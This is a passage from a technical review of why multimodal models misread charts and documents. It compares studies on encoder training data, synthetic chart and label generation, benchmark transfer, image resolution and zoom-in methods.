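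Another comparison by Fan and colleagues bears more directly on the claim that encoders read badly because they learn from natural photographs. They trained encoders on ImageNet, which contains 1.28 million pictures, mostly photographs of objects. These encoders average between 20 and 21 on the reading tests, whether they have 1 billion or 5 billion parameters. When the same designs are trained on unfiltered web images, their scores rise from 23 to 30 as they grow. The ImageNet encoders were trained on only about a fifth as many examples, and far less varied ones, so the absence of text is one of several possible reasons for the gap.

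### Small images and a frozen encoder

At 224 pixels a side, most of the print on a full page is too small to read, so the gains on documents probably come from headings, large text and layout. Even the best encoder in the table got most questions about documents wrong. Low resolution is a separate cause of failure, as reading scores rise steeply when the images are larger.

Freezing the encoder makes the comparison fair, but the developers of models such as Qwen3-VL keep training theirs, partly on pages. An encoder that started with less suitable images could catch up during this training. Fan and colleagues also filtered the images only for the self-supervised method. Most multimodal models use encoders that learned from captions, and these may gain less from filtering because training on captions already encourages some reading.

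Concentrating training on so few images lowers scores on other tasks, and the drop is larger for smaller encoders. For an encoder with 1 billion parameters, training on charts, tables and documents raised the reading average from 23 to 35 but lowered the average on general questions from 71.1 to 66.5. Its score on MMVP, which asks about visual details that encoders like CLIP often miss, fell from 37 to 21. The 2-billion-parameter encoder's MMVP score did not fall.

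The lighter filter looks like the best compromise, since it improved reading without lowering scores on general questions. Nearly all of its apparent 4.6-point gain on questions that need knowledge comes from one test, MathVista, and that encoder's MathVista score may be a copying error. The score is 31.4, the same as the encoder's ChartQA score and about twice what the other two encoders got.

### Taking the text out

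If pages and charts teach an encoder to read, removing text from the training images should make it read worse. Cao and colleagues ran nearly this experiment at Apple in 2023, though their goal was to improve CLIP. They trained the same small CLIP encoder for 340,000 steps on each of four versions of Apple's data. They tested each trained encoder on ImageNet photographs, with and without the name of a wrong category written on each picture.

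| Training images | Correct on ImageNet | Correct with a misleading word added |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| A random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The misleading words hardly affected the encoder trained without text. That encoder also recognised ordinary photographs slightly better, although the advantage shrank to 0.3 points with a larger encoder. The blurred version still lost 23 points to the misleading words, probably because the text-detection program had missed some text.

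Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the filtered encoder could still read. They expected that it might not, and proposed using a separate OCR program to read text. The encoder ignored wrong labels, which suggests that it couldn't read them but doesn't prove it.

Lin and colleagues did measure reading. They trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION-2B images in which their detector had found no text, then measured the similarity between its embeddings of pictures of single words and of the same words as text. The average similarity was 0.163, against 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable. The new model was also trained on far less data than the other two and was weaker at recognising objects.

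Their smaller experiment is better controlled. They pretrained BLIP, a model that can match captions to images and write them, on three sets of 3 million LAION images, then fine-tuned each copy on question answering. Pretraining only on images with text gave 19.1% on TextVQA, compared with 15.4% for a random mixture and 13.7% for images without text. On questions about ordinary photographs the order was reversed, but the scores ranged only from 68.9% to 71.2%.

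More text in the images did not always help. Lin and colleagues kept only images whose match with the caption depended heavily on the text in the image. As they made this selection stricter, accuracy on TextVQA reached 21.1%, then fell to 18.4% at the strictest setting. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, to 64.2%. Fan and colleagues saw no such decline, even though they kept only 1.3% of their images. They trained a much larger encoder on many more examples, and their method doesn't rely on captions. In Lin's strictest selection, the captions may have contained little beyond the words printed in the images.

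In these experiments, encoders read better when their training images contain more text and worse when those images contain none. Lin and colleagues didn't include dense pages in their reading tests, though, so their results can't show whether the same is true there.

### Retraining CLIP on charts

An encoder can also be at fault by keeping the right information in a form that the language model can't use. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, tried to separate missing information, which they call the vision encoder bottleneck, from unused information, which they call the extraction bottleneck.

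One study started with the CLIP encoder from LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on chart images, each paired with one correct caption and one or more wrong ones. The original CLIP picked the correct caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 21.3% for guessing. On FigureQA, which has only two captions per chart, it did no better than chance.

They then trained CLIP further on about 8 million captions, mostly of charts. In one version, each batch also contained deliberately false captions, a method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used for word order. For a chart showing that 76.3% of children in Malawi were anaemic in 1991, the figure in the false caption was 40.6%. They then built multimodal models around each encoder and trained them on 250,000 chart examples with the encoder frozen.

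| Encoder | Picks the correct caption | 13-billion-parameter model, chart questions | 3.8-billion-parameter model, chart questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.5% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP retrained on charts | 41.5% | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| CLIP retrained with false captions added | 51.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% |

The caption test and the question tests cover different sets of benchmarks, so scores can't be compared across columns. Within each column, the chart-trained encoders score highest. But the choice of encoder made far less difference to the multimodal models than the caption test results suggest.

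The larger model with the original CLIP got 25.9% before chart training. Training the language model and connector on charts added 27.3 points, and replacing the encoder with the best retrained one added another 2.8. The original CLIP had failed to tell a true caption from a false one, but the model that used it frozen got 78.4% on FigureQA, so the information must have been in the visual tokens.

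The researchers repeated the training with randomly initialised encoder weights to check that the model wasn't simply guessing well, and that version never learned the chart task. Still, some of the 27.3 points probably come from learning what kind of answer these tests require, not from better vision.

The smaller language model gained more from a better encoder, 4.7 points versus 2.8 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation consistent with this. Choosing a caption by comparing two vectors works only if the encoder represents the relevant information simply. A language model can extract information that is stored less simply, and a larger one presumably does so more easily. Training the encoder on charts makes the information more accessible, which helps most when the language model is weak or has seen few charts.

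Training the language model on more charts also narrowed the gap between the original and retrained encoders. When Liu and colleagues trained on up to 800,000 examples from a single collection, the model with the original CLIP encoder reached 95% on the easier questions of DVQA, a set of software-generated bar charts. The retrained encoder's lead fell from over 5 points to about 1 on these questions, and from over 4 to about 1 on PlotQA. It stayed about 4 points ahead on DVQA's harder questions, so the original encoder seems to lose or obscure some details.

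This is good evidence against the argument's claim that later training can't recover what the encoder discarded, at least for simple charts, but weaker evidence for harder ones. The largest gains came on collections that had also supplied training data. For the larger model, retraining the encoder raised the score by 1.9 points on ChartQA, whose charts come from real publications, and lowered scores on two of the other tests by less than a point. Even the best model got only 45% on PlotQA, which accepts numbers within 5% of the true value. The study tried only one encoder, at a resolution of 336 by 336 pixels.

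### Better captions for the same images

*OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the training images fixed and changed the captions, whereas Fan and colleagues changed the images and did not use the captions. The *OpenVision 2* encoder learns by captioning. It turns each image into visual tokens, and a text decoder writes the caption from about a third of them.

They compared three kinds of caption for the same collection of about a billion web images: the text that accompanied each image on the web, a description a multimodal model wrote from the image alone, and a description it wrote from both the image and the web text. The table shows how multimodal models built on each encoder performed. OCRBench scores are out of 1,000.

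| Captions | TextVQA | ChartQA | OCRBench | GQA (ordinary photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 51.8 | 12.3 | 238 | 55.4 |
| Written from the image | 56.9 | 12.9 | 291 | 61.9 |
| Written from the image and web text | 56.5 | 13.1 | 303 | 61.2 |

Written captions helped with reading, and giving the captioning model the web text helped a little more on OCRBench, perhaps because web text often includes names and titles from the picture. But scores on photographs improved by as much as scores on TextVQA, so better captions seem to improve the encoder in general rather than its reading in particular.

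ChartQA scores barely changed, probably for a reason outside the encoder. All three models used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, whose instruction tuning includes few charts. An OpenVision 2 encoder of the same resolution scores about 60 with a newer recipe that has more chart and document examples and divides images into tiles. A weak training stage for the language model can therefore hide differences between encoders, as the extraction bottleneck would predict.

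### Encoders that start from documents or from language

*MonkeyOCRv2* applies the natural-photograph argument by pretraining an encoder from scratch on documents. The paper lists the training data of CLIP and SigLIP 2 as natural images, which fits poorly with Lin and colleagues' finding that over half of LAION-2B's images contain text. Its own collection has 113 million images in 17 languages. Of these, 8 million are whole pages and the rest are crops such as text blocks, tables and formulas. A little under half of the collection is synthetic.

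The encoder learns to write out the text in an image and reconstruct the image's pixels at the same time. The developers then froze it and connected it to a small language model. With identical training data and settings, this model beat versions built on CLIP, DINO and SAM (an encoder trained to outline objects) on eight tests of document understanding. Accuracy also rose when the encoder replaced the original ones in older text-recognition systems. CRNN, for example, improved from 58.7% to 67.3%.

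So even a small document encoder helps. MonkeyOCRv2's encoder has about 100 million parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the one in Fan and colleagues' main experiment. But the comparison changes both the images and the training task. CLIP is trained to match whole images to short captions, while MonkeyOCRv2 is trained to account for every character. The reconstruction task also matters by itself. At low resolution, adding it nearly halved the accuracy gap between ordinary and scrambled text, which suggests that the model relied less on expectations about what the text would say.

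Fan and colleagues found that the training task had a similar effect when they kept the images fixed. They trained encoders of the same size with a method that hides parts of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels from the encoder's output. At 2 billion parameters, these encoders averaged about 30 on the four reading tests, against 26.8 for encoders trained with the DINOv2 method on the same unfiltered images. They did worse than the DINOv2 encoders in the other categories.

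Training on more pages doesn't always improve reading. When Ge and colleagues doubled the text-recognition training of one of their small models without a vision encoder, the model benefited no more from the layout of document images than before. Smaller image patches didn't help either. A somewhat larger model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, which was trained on web images and captions, benefited more than ten times as much. Larger models without an encoder nearly catch up, but SigLIP 2's advantage over the small model shows that web images and captions already teach a good deal of reading.

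Pretraining on text can also give an encoder some of its skill at reading text in images. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) started an encoder from the weights of a text-only language model and trained it on general multimodal data that contained no document-parsing examples. The encoder beat a pretrained SigLIP 2 by 77 points out of 1,000 on OCRBench and trailed it by only 0.4 points on the average of six general tests.

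The randomly initialised encoder never reached 672 on OCRBench, a score the other encoder reached early in training. Its weakness was specific to reading. It did better than the other encoder on 8 of the 16 vision tests, including BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, where it scored 52.9 against 43.4.

This gain did not come from training on extra pages. Prior knowledge of how words are built may have helped the encoder learn more useful representations of letters. The encoder may also have a language prior, which would improve its reading of OCRBench's ordinary words but worsen its reading of misspelt ones. Testing both encoders on altered text, such as the FaithC4 pages, would show which explanation is right.

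### Teaching the language model with page images

The language model can learn from page images while the vision encoder stays frozen. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining existing models on a large set of scientific PDFs, in two versions. In one, they converted the pages to text with the parser MinerU2.5. In the other, they rendered the same pages as images, passed them through a frozen vision encoder and discarded the visual tokens for blank areas.

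With text, a language model learns to predict the next token. Zhang and colleagues gave the visual tokens an equivalent task:

1. The language model reads a page's visual tokens in order, row by row.
2. After each token, it predicts the vector of the next one.
3. Training rewards a prediction that lies closer to the correct vector than to the other vectors in the batch, much as CLIP's training does with captions.

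The training needs no captions or transcripts. The page images took up about 20 billion tokens and the parsed text 80 billion. Both versions also continued to train on ordinary text and then had the same fine-tuning.

| Model and extra training | ChartQAPro | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 58.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5, parsed text | 56.4 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5, page images | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, none | 21.0 | 39.8 |
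| Llama 3.2 Vision, parsed text | 22.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, page images | 27.7 | 44.4 |

For both models, training on page images of papers gave ChartQAPro scores 5.4 points higher than training on the parsed text of the same papers. Training on the parsed text did little for charts, so the gain doesn't come simply from knowing more science. The encoder never changed, so the improvement must come from the language model and the layer that feeds it visual tokens, which fits what Liu and colleagues found with charts.

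The training also raised the average cosine similarity between Qwen3.5's internal vectors for a page image and for the same page's text from 0.63 to 0.91. Given a page image and 100 candidate texts, the model trained on page images found the matching text 99% of the time, while the comparison model found it 64% of the time.

Some of the differences are small. Qwen3.5's 1.2-point rise on MathVista could disappear in a second run, because the scores come from a single attempt at each question. The pages all came from scientific papers, which are full of figures and equations. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage over parsed text was largest on questions about visually dense pages and roughly zero on pages that were mostly text, so this kind of training might help very little with insurance policies or contracts. Neither ChartQAPro nor MathVista measures how accurately a model copies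 a page.

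## Does synthetic training data repair the failures?

Instruction tuning needs images paired with questions and correct answers. These examples are expensive to make for charts and documents because someone has to read each image closely to write the answer. Developers therefore often have a program produce the image and the answer together.

Synthetic training data suits text-rich images because most of them are made by code. A spreadsheet program draws a chart from a table of numbers, and a browser draws an invoice from HTML. A chart drawn for training is therefore as genuine as one in a company report, though it may be plainer. Generated photographs, however, only imitate real ones. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), an image classifier trained on real photographs got 73.0% of real test photographs right, while the best of 13 classifiers trained on generated images got 45.5%. One of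 the 13 scored 97.9% on other images from its own generator and 9.9% on real photographs.

### A nutrition label, from code to question

Yang and colleagues, who attribute the failures on text-rich images to a shortage of varied examples, built a system called CoSyn in 2025. The user names a type of image q, such as "nutrition fact labels". A language model writes code C, running the code gives the image I, and a language model writes the questions and answers T from the code:

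P(I, T | q) = P(C | q) × P(I | C) × P(T | C)

For one label, the steps might go like this:

1. The language model receives a one-sentence description of a person, say a hiker who watches their salt intake, and proposes a topic: the label on a bag of trail mix.
2. It invents the contents, such as 8 servings per bag and 160 mg of sodium per serving.
3. It writes HTML that lays these out as a label, and a browser renders the page as an image.
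4. A second language model reads the data and the HTML and writes a question, an explanation and a short answer. If the question is how much sodium the whole bag contains, the answer is 8 × 160 = 1,280 mg.

No model receives the picture as input at any stage, so the answer can't contain a misread digit. It can still contain an arithmetic error, because the second model calculates the sum itself. The descriptions of people are included for variety, since language models tend to repeat themselves when given the same request many times.

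CoSyn produced 400,000 images in nine categories, including charts, documents, tables, circuit diagrams and sheet music, with 2.7 million rows of questions and answers. The whole set cost about $8,000. The code that generates each image also determines where everything in it is, so the team could make examples that teach a model to point. After training on 65,000 such images, a model clicked the right place on screenshots 68.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% after training on 155,000 human-annotated images.

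### Which training data helped?

The CoSyn model combines the CLIP encoder from LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. It cuts each image into overlapping crops, up to 25 at test time, so the encoder receives pages in far more detail than it did in LLaVA-1.5. The encoder was also trained further, along with the rest of the model.

The model was trained on different combinations of three kinds of data: the synthetic set, about a million images from other academic datasets, and 138,000 images from the training portions of the tests. The last column below is the average over seven tests. TableVQA consists of questions about images of tables.

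| Training data | ChartQA | DocVQA | TableVQA | TextVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other academic data | 60.7 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| Synthetic | 79.4 | 80.5 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 70.5 |
| Other academic + synthetic | 80.8 | 82.9 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Tests' own + other academic | 81.4 | 87.9 | 53.6 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| All three | 86.3 | 90.0 | 65.8 | 82.0 | 80.9 |

The models in the first three rows saw nothing from the seven tests. Among these, 400,000 synthetic images helped much more than a million academic ones. Adding the synthetic set to the other two kinds of data still raised the average by 3.6 points, mostly from gains on tables and charts. On the photographs of TextVQA, the gain was 0.2 points, and synthetic data alone did worse than the academic data.

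The full model's average of 80.9 beat GPT-4V (72.8), Gemini 1.5 Flash (76.2) and Llama 3.2 11B (77.0), all of which are now old. Its lead over Gemini, and more than half of its lead over GPT-4V, depends on ScreenQA, a test about app screenshots. The CoSyn model scored 80.1 on ScreenQA, while Gemini and GPT-4V scored about 40, perhaps partly because the test rewards answers that use the exact words of a short reference answer. Without ScreenQA, the averages are 81.1 for the CoSyn model, 82.3 for Gemini and 78.1 for GPT-4V. The model that saw no data from the tests drops to 74.2, below both. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because every row uses the same model and the same tests.

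### Photographs of real labels

To test whether the method could teach a task that no existing dataset covered, the team wrote NutritionQA, a set of 100 questions about photographs of nutrition labels. Open models trained on millions of images did poorly compared with GPT-4V, as did the team's own model without synthetic data. When trained with the 400,000 synthetic images, the team's model matched GPT-4V. The team then generated 7,000 synthetic nutrition labels, and a model instruction-tuned only on those beat most of the open models.

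The CoSyn model's result on nutrition labels shows real transfer from rendered images to photographs, but the test had only 100 questions, so the score of 76% has a standard error of about four points. The model reached that score when it reasoned step by step, and scored 62% when it gave only a short answer. Nutrition labels are also a favourable case, because they print every value and their layout hardly changes from one package to the next.

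### Mistakes from the generating model

The method's results depend on the models that write the code and the questions. When the CoSyn team generated 100,000 charts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model trained on them scored 77.2% on ChartQA, compared with 72.4% when GPT-4o was the generator. The team also noticed that GPT-4o's code failed more often.

*ChartNet* generated synthetic charts at a larger scale, starting from 150,000 existing chart images. A multimodal model wrote code that roughly redrew each image, and a language model repeatedly rewrote that code to produce new chart types and topics. The result is 1.5 million charts of 24 types, drawn with six plotting libraries. About 77% of the scripts ran. The multimodal model then discarded the 36.5% of images in which it detected faults such as overlapping text or cropped labels.

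People checked 3,157 charts to test the filter. Before filtering, 14.9% had faults that made them harder to read, and afterwards 5.9% did. If those rates hold for the whole collection, nearly 90,000 faulty charts remain, and more than two thirds of the discarded charts had no such faults. The answers are less certain than in CoSyn's label example, because a language model infers each answer from another model's description of the chart.

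To keep such errors out, *ChartVerse* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates the answer before the question. A language model reads a chart's code and writes a short script that calculates an answer from the data. The model then writes a question to fit that answer and answers the question itself from the code. The team keeps the pair only if the two answers agree. A stronger multimodal model, the teacher, then attempts each question three times, and the team retains only the questions it gets right at least once and wrong at least once. Training the student model on only the teacher's correct attempts may be why the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 64.1% on seven chart tests, compared with 62.9% for the 30-billion-parameter teacher.

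Real charts have the opposite problem, since they look right but come without their data. *BigCharts-R1* (Masry, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write code that redrew charts collected from the web and older datasets, then discarded the originals. If Gemini misreads a bar of 40 as 45, the redrawn chart shows 45, so the answer still matches the chart. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the redrawn charts got 36.0% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, compared with 30.9% for one trained on the original charts with answers that Gemini had read from the images. Exact answers seem to have mattered more than authentic images, although the model trained on redrawn charts did slightly worse on CharXiv's descriptive questions.

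### From rendered charts to photographed ones

*ChartNet* reports gains from training on its dataset on two public tests of real charts. On the first, where models write plotting code to reproduce a chart, a 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.8 to 58.4. On the second, ChartCap, which compares a model's description of a chart with a reference text, the same model's BLEU score rose from 1.6 to 12.4, but a 7-billion-parameter model's rose only from 6.4 to 7.1. ChartNet's training data includes both tasks, so some of these gains probably come from learning what kind of output each task requires.

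Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *ChartArena*. Their benchmark has 2,400 charts in English and Chinese, split equally among digital images from sources such as papers and financial reports, photographs of printed pages or screens, and photographs of hand-drawn charts. A model has to turn each chart into a table or a diagram in code. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter OCR model first on 4 million synthetic charts, 1.2 million of them from ChartNet, and then on 80,000 charts annotated by people. Of these, 60,000 were synthetic and 20,000 were new images, including scans of printed and hand-drawn charts. The scores below are for charts that plot numbers, under a lenient tolerance.

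| Stage | Digital | Printed, photographed | Hand-drawn, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3 | 49.7 | 37.4 |
| After 4 million synthetic charts | 62.5 | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| After 80,000 annotated charts | 63.1 | 57.8 | 44.9 |

The synthetic charts improved results on real charts when the image was clean, but barely helped with photographs. The much smaller second stage did the reverse. It also warped the synthetic images and varied their fonts, which may account for some of the gain, but the new images probably account for most of it, since millions of synthetic charts had already failed to help with photographs.

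NutritionQA seems to contradict this, because there the training images were rendered and the test images were photographs, but its task is easier. A question about a label needs one or two printed numbers, whereas ChartArena scores every value in the chart, and a model has to estimate many of them from marks that tilt or glare can distort. The ChartArena team's final model, which also learned to state a chart's title and axes before writing the table, averaged 49.5 on English charts of all types, up from 41.0 before training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2.

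### Better at charts, or better at the test?

A model can also learn patterns specific to one question set. A language model wrote nearly three quarters of ChartQA's training questions, while people wrote half of its test questions. Without synthetic data, the CoSyn team's model correctly answered 92.2% of the machine-written test questions and 70.4% of the human-written ones. With synthetic data, the scores rose to 93.4% and 79.1%. The more varied training questions helped mainly on the human-written test questions, which were less predictable.

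Synthetic data can have the same fault as ChartQA. In *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on four training sets in turn. ChartQA contains real charts, and the other three sets are synthetic. One of these, ECD, is their own set of 10,500 charts that imitate scientific figures with several panels, annotations and zoomed-in insets.

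| Training set | Score on its own test, before → after | CharXiv (35.1 before) |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 64.6 → 68.9 | 35.2 |
| ChartBench | 58.6 → 75.1 | 32.9 |
| ReachQA | 15.7 → 24.4 | 30.7 |
| ECD | 11.0 → 31.6 | 51.6 |

Every training set improved the model's score on that set's own test, but two of the synthetic sets made the model worse on real scientific charts. ChartBench consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, which probably explains why training on it produced a large gain that did not transfer.

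ECD's gain of 16.5 points on CharXiv is impressive, particularly because the vision encoder was frozen. Nearly all of it comes from the descriptive questions, on which accuracy rose from 38.9% to 59.1%, while accuracy on the reasoning questions rose only from 19.7% to 21.8%. The same training on the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised descriptive accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered reasoning accuracy by one point.

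Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Chart-CoCa*, found the same split. Their program extracted titles, tick labels and legends from the plotting code and turned them into questions modeled on CharXiv's descriptive questions. Direct fine-tuning on these raised an 8-billion-parameter model's descriptive score from 54.1% to 59.0% but lowered its reasoning score from 23.6% to 21.9%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model copy a teacher's, may limit this damage. Masry and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 39.4% on CharXiv's reasoning questions after fine-tuning and returned to 41.3% after reinforcement learning. Its score on CharXiv's descriptive questions also ended where it began, at about 67%. Over the same training, its ChartQA score rose from 76.5% to 89.8%, but much of the reinforcement learning data came from ChartQA and none from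 CharXiv. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 4.8 points on CharXiv's reasoning questions, so a weaker model seems to have more to learn from such data.

### Variety and volume

Adding more charts of the same kind stops improving the CharXiv score fairly soon. When the ECD team increased its training set from 2,000 to 20,000 images, the score rose from 40.5 to 48.9, but with 40,000 images it was 48.3. The score on ReachQA, whose test charts are synthetic, was still rising at 40,000 images. Increasing the number of chart types from 5 to 29, with the number of images fixed, improved the CharXiv score.

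Drawing the synthetic charts with several tools also helps, but only slightly. In the CoSyn experiments, a model trained on 45,000 charts from five tools scored 75.2% on ChartQA, compared with 73.9% for one trained on the same number from a single plotting library.

Liu and colleagues select difficult charts by having a small model redraw each one as code eight times and keeping only those whose versions vary enough. A simple bar chart comes out nearly the same every time, while a crowded one varies. By this measure, their charts are more complex than those of nine older datasets, including CoSyn's. On ChartMuseum, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.2%, compared with 44.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking. The best model of July 2026 scored 86%, so better data for a small model closes only a little of the gap.

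### Professional charts

None of these projects reports a score on Chartography's professional charts. In principle, synthetic data could help with some of the errors models make on them. CoSyn's chart types already include candlestick, contour and rose charts. The code for a three-dimensional surface contains the exact height at every point, so a program could generate unlimited practice in following grid lines back to the axes.

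The training would also have to reward precision. For a numeric answer ŷ when the true value is y, Masry and colleagues' reinforcement learning gives a reward of

1 / (1 + |ŷ − y| / |y|)

An answer that is 10% off receives 91% of the full reward, and one that is 50% off still receives 67%. On Chartography's growth chart, an answer half a percent outside the accepted range counts as a failure.

Other questions depend on knowledge that the plotting code doesn't contain. A program could easily redraw the design chart for riprap aprons with new curves. But to write a useful question about a flow below a curve's range, the language model would have to know which value engineers use in that case. If it extended the curve instead, as many models did on Chartography, models trained on the data would learn the same mistake. The CoSyn team expects that specialised fields will need experts to check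 that the generated data is relevant and covers the field.

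## What else could cause the failures?

A page may reach the encoder too small to read, which more training data won't fix. A model may also read the page correctly but answer without working through the problem, or its language model may fail to use details that the encoder captured. Researchers can test these explanations by changing a trained model's input, for example by giving it a larger image or a correct transcript.

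### Letters two pixels tall

An A4 page is 842 points high, and lower-case letters such as "e" in 10-point type are about 5 points tall. On an image H pixels high, this gives

letter height ≈ 5 × H / 842 pixels

At LLaVA-1.5's input height of 336 pixels, the letters are 2 pixels tall, which is too few to tell an "e" from a "c". At 1,540 pixels they are about 9 pixels tall. Training can't restore detail lost at low resolution. When two letters look the same, only context can tell them apart, and a model that relies on context may rewrite the text.

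Fan and colleagues also gave larger images to their 7-billion-parameter encoder. It averaged 39.4 on the four reading tests with images of 224 pixels a side and, after brief further training, 50.4 at 378 pixels and 55.1 at 518. Its scores on general questions changed by no more than about a point. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, gained 14 and 16 points on the reading tests when their images grew from 224 to 384 pixels.

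The self-supervised encoder's gain of 15.7 points is slightly larger than the 13.6 that a smaller one gained from training only on charts, tables and documents. But larger images don't help every encoder. The released DINOv2 scored only 21.2 with 518-pixel images, while an encoder of about the same size that Fan and colleagues trained on web images scored 23 with 224-pixel images. DINOv2's training images are closer to those in classic vision tests, and it probably learned too little about text to benefit from the extra detail.

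### How much text fits in a token

Resolution also determines the number of visual tokens. Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) rendered English books as images and packed increasing amounts of text into a fixed number of tokens in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* DeepSeek-OCR copied short texts almost perfectly. As the texts grew longer, its errors became erratic, and it could copy one page almost perfectly but badly garble another of the same length. Beyond a certain length it failed completely, with a normalised edit distance above 0.6.

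They fitted a formula for the odds of such a collapse:

odds ∝ G^5.53 × V^2.91

Here G is the number of characters per visual token and V is the number of text lines that fit in the height of one encoder patch. Doubling G while V stays the same multiplies the odds by 2^5.53, or about 46. The same exponents fitted InternVL3.5-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model.

The erratic errors came from the patch grid. When the researchers moved a page by a few pixels, the patch boundaries cut the text in different places, and nearly every garbled page had at least one position where the edit distance fell below 0.05. A user can't know the best position in advance, but comparing transcripts of several shifted copies might expose such errors.

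Moving the page didn't help after the collapse. To test whether the letters had become too small, the researchers pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, keeping the letters equally large. The model still read the short texts better, so they conclude that the long texts exceeded what the tokens could hold. However, each token that covers text holds about the same number of letters in both cases, because the short texts only leave more of the canvas blank. The model may instead have lost its place while writing out more than 15,000 characters.

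*Loud and Clear* (2026) tests the effects of sharpness and the number of image tokens separately, using questions about document pages. It shrinks each page to set how much detail survives, then resizes it to produce a chosen number of tokens. Accuracy rose with both sharpness and the number of tokens when the other was held constant. Enlarging a shrunken page adds no detail, so the extra tokens must have helped the model use the detail that was already there.

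Sharper images help only up to a point. Clavié and Brand (2025), in *TIL*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about text rendered as images equally well at 72 and 300 pixels per inch. At 72, an A4 page is about 842 pixels high, so 10-point letters are 5 pixels tall. That seems to be enough for answering questions about clean print, though not necessarily for copying every character. All the models they tested did much worse when the text ran over many pages, which sharper images wouldn't fix.

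### Cropping and zooming

Zooming gives a model more detail without enlarging every page. In *InSight-doc* (2026), the model first receives shrunken pages of a long document. It can request a closer view of a region by giving the page number, a description of the region and the coordinates of a box around it. A program then crops the region from the original image and adds it to the model's input. The model can repeat this several times before answering.

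*Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (Hu, Xu and Hu, 2026) measured how much accuracy zooming can recover. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 47.9 on five text-rich tests with 98 visual tokens per image, and 81.8 with 392. An A4 page squeezed into 98 tokens would be about 377 pixels high, with letters just over 2 pixels tall.

Their method works as follows:

1. The model receives a small view of the image, the question and a special "look" token.
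2. The part of the image to which this token attends most becomes the window.
3. A program cuts the window from the original image and encodes it with the same number of visual tokens as the small view.
4. The model answers from both views.

Models can't easily locate text they can't read. When Qwen3-VL-4B answered from a small view, a window around its peak attention covered 54% of the relevant area, compared with 83% when it answered from a view with 1,568 tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the look token, given the small view, to point to where the model attends on the large one.

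The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores with 196 tokens per view. The middle column shows its scores after training only the look token.

| Test | Small view only | With zoom, model unchanged | With zoom, model trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 78.1 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| InfographicVQA | 50.2 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| V-CoT-Doc (documents) | 67.0 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| TextVQA | 73.6 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| ChartQA | 83.2 | 80.6 | 87.6 |

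Zooming in raised the unchanged model's score on infographics by 22 points, so the model could already read much of the text once it was large enough. Low resolution is therefore a serious alternative to training data as an explanation for the failures. Zooming uses twice as many tokens, but the fully trained version beat a single view with twice the token budget by 1.8 to 7.0 points across the three model sizes tested.

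The unchanged model did slightly worse on ChartQA, where the small view was already legible. In a separate test with a simpler crop, zooming lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points when the original image had less than 1.6 times as many pixels as the small view, and raised it by 10.3 to 15.1 points when the original had more than 18 times as many. The token limits are also much tighter than Qwen3-VL's usual ones, so resolution probably causes a smaller share of the errors at normal settings.

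Higher scores after training a model to zoom don't prove that it had been missing detail. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which training the language side without extra crops produced strong gains. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) refers to studies that attribute most of the improvement to the model's own abilities rather than to the crops.

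### The same question, typed and pictured

Sun, Yuan and colleagues gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of text (*Reading, Not Thinking*, 2026). For five of the seven benchmarks, they rendered the questions in black on a white image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The other two used pages from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia.

The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the fourth column, the model first transcribed the image and then answered from its transcript. For the last column, the researchers added "Please think step-by-step." to the text in the image.

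| Model | Typed text | Image | Image, transcribed first | Image, told to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | not tested |

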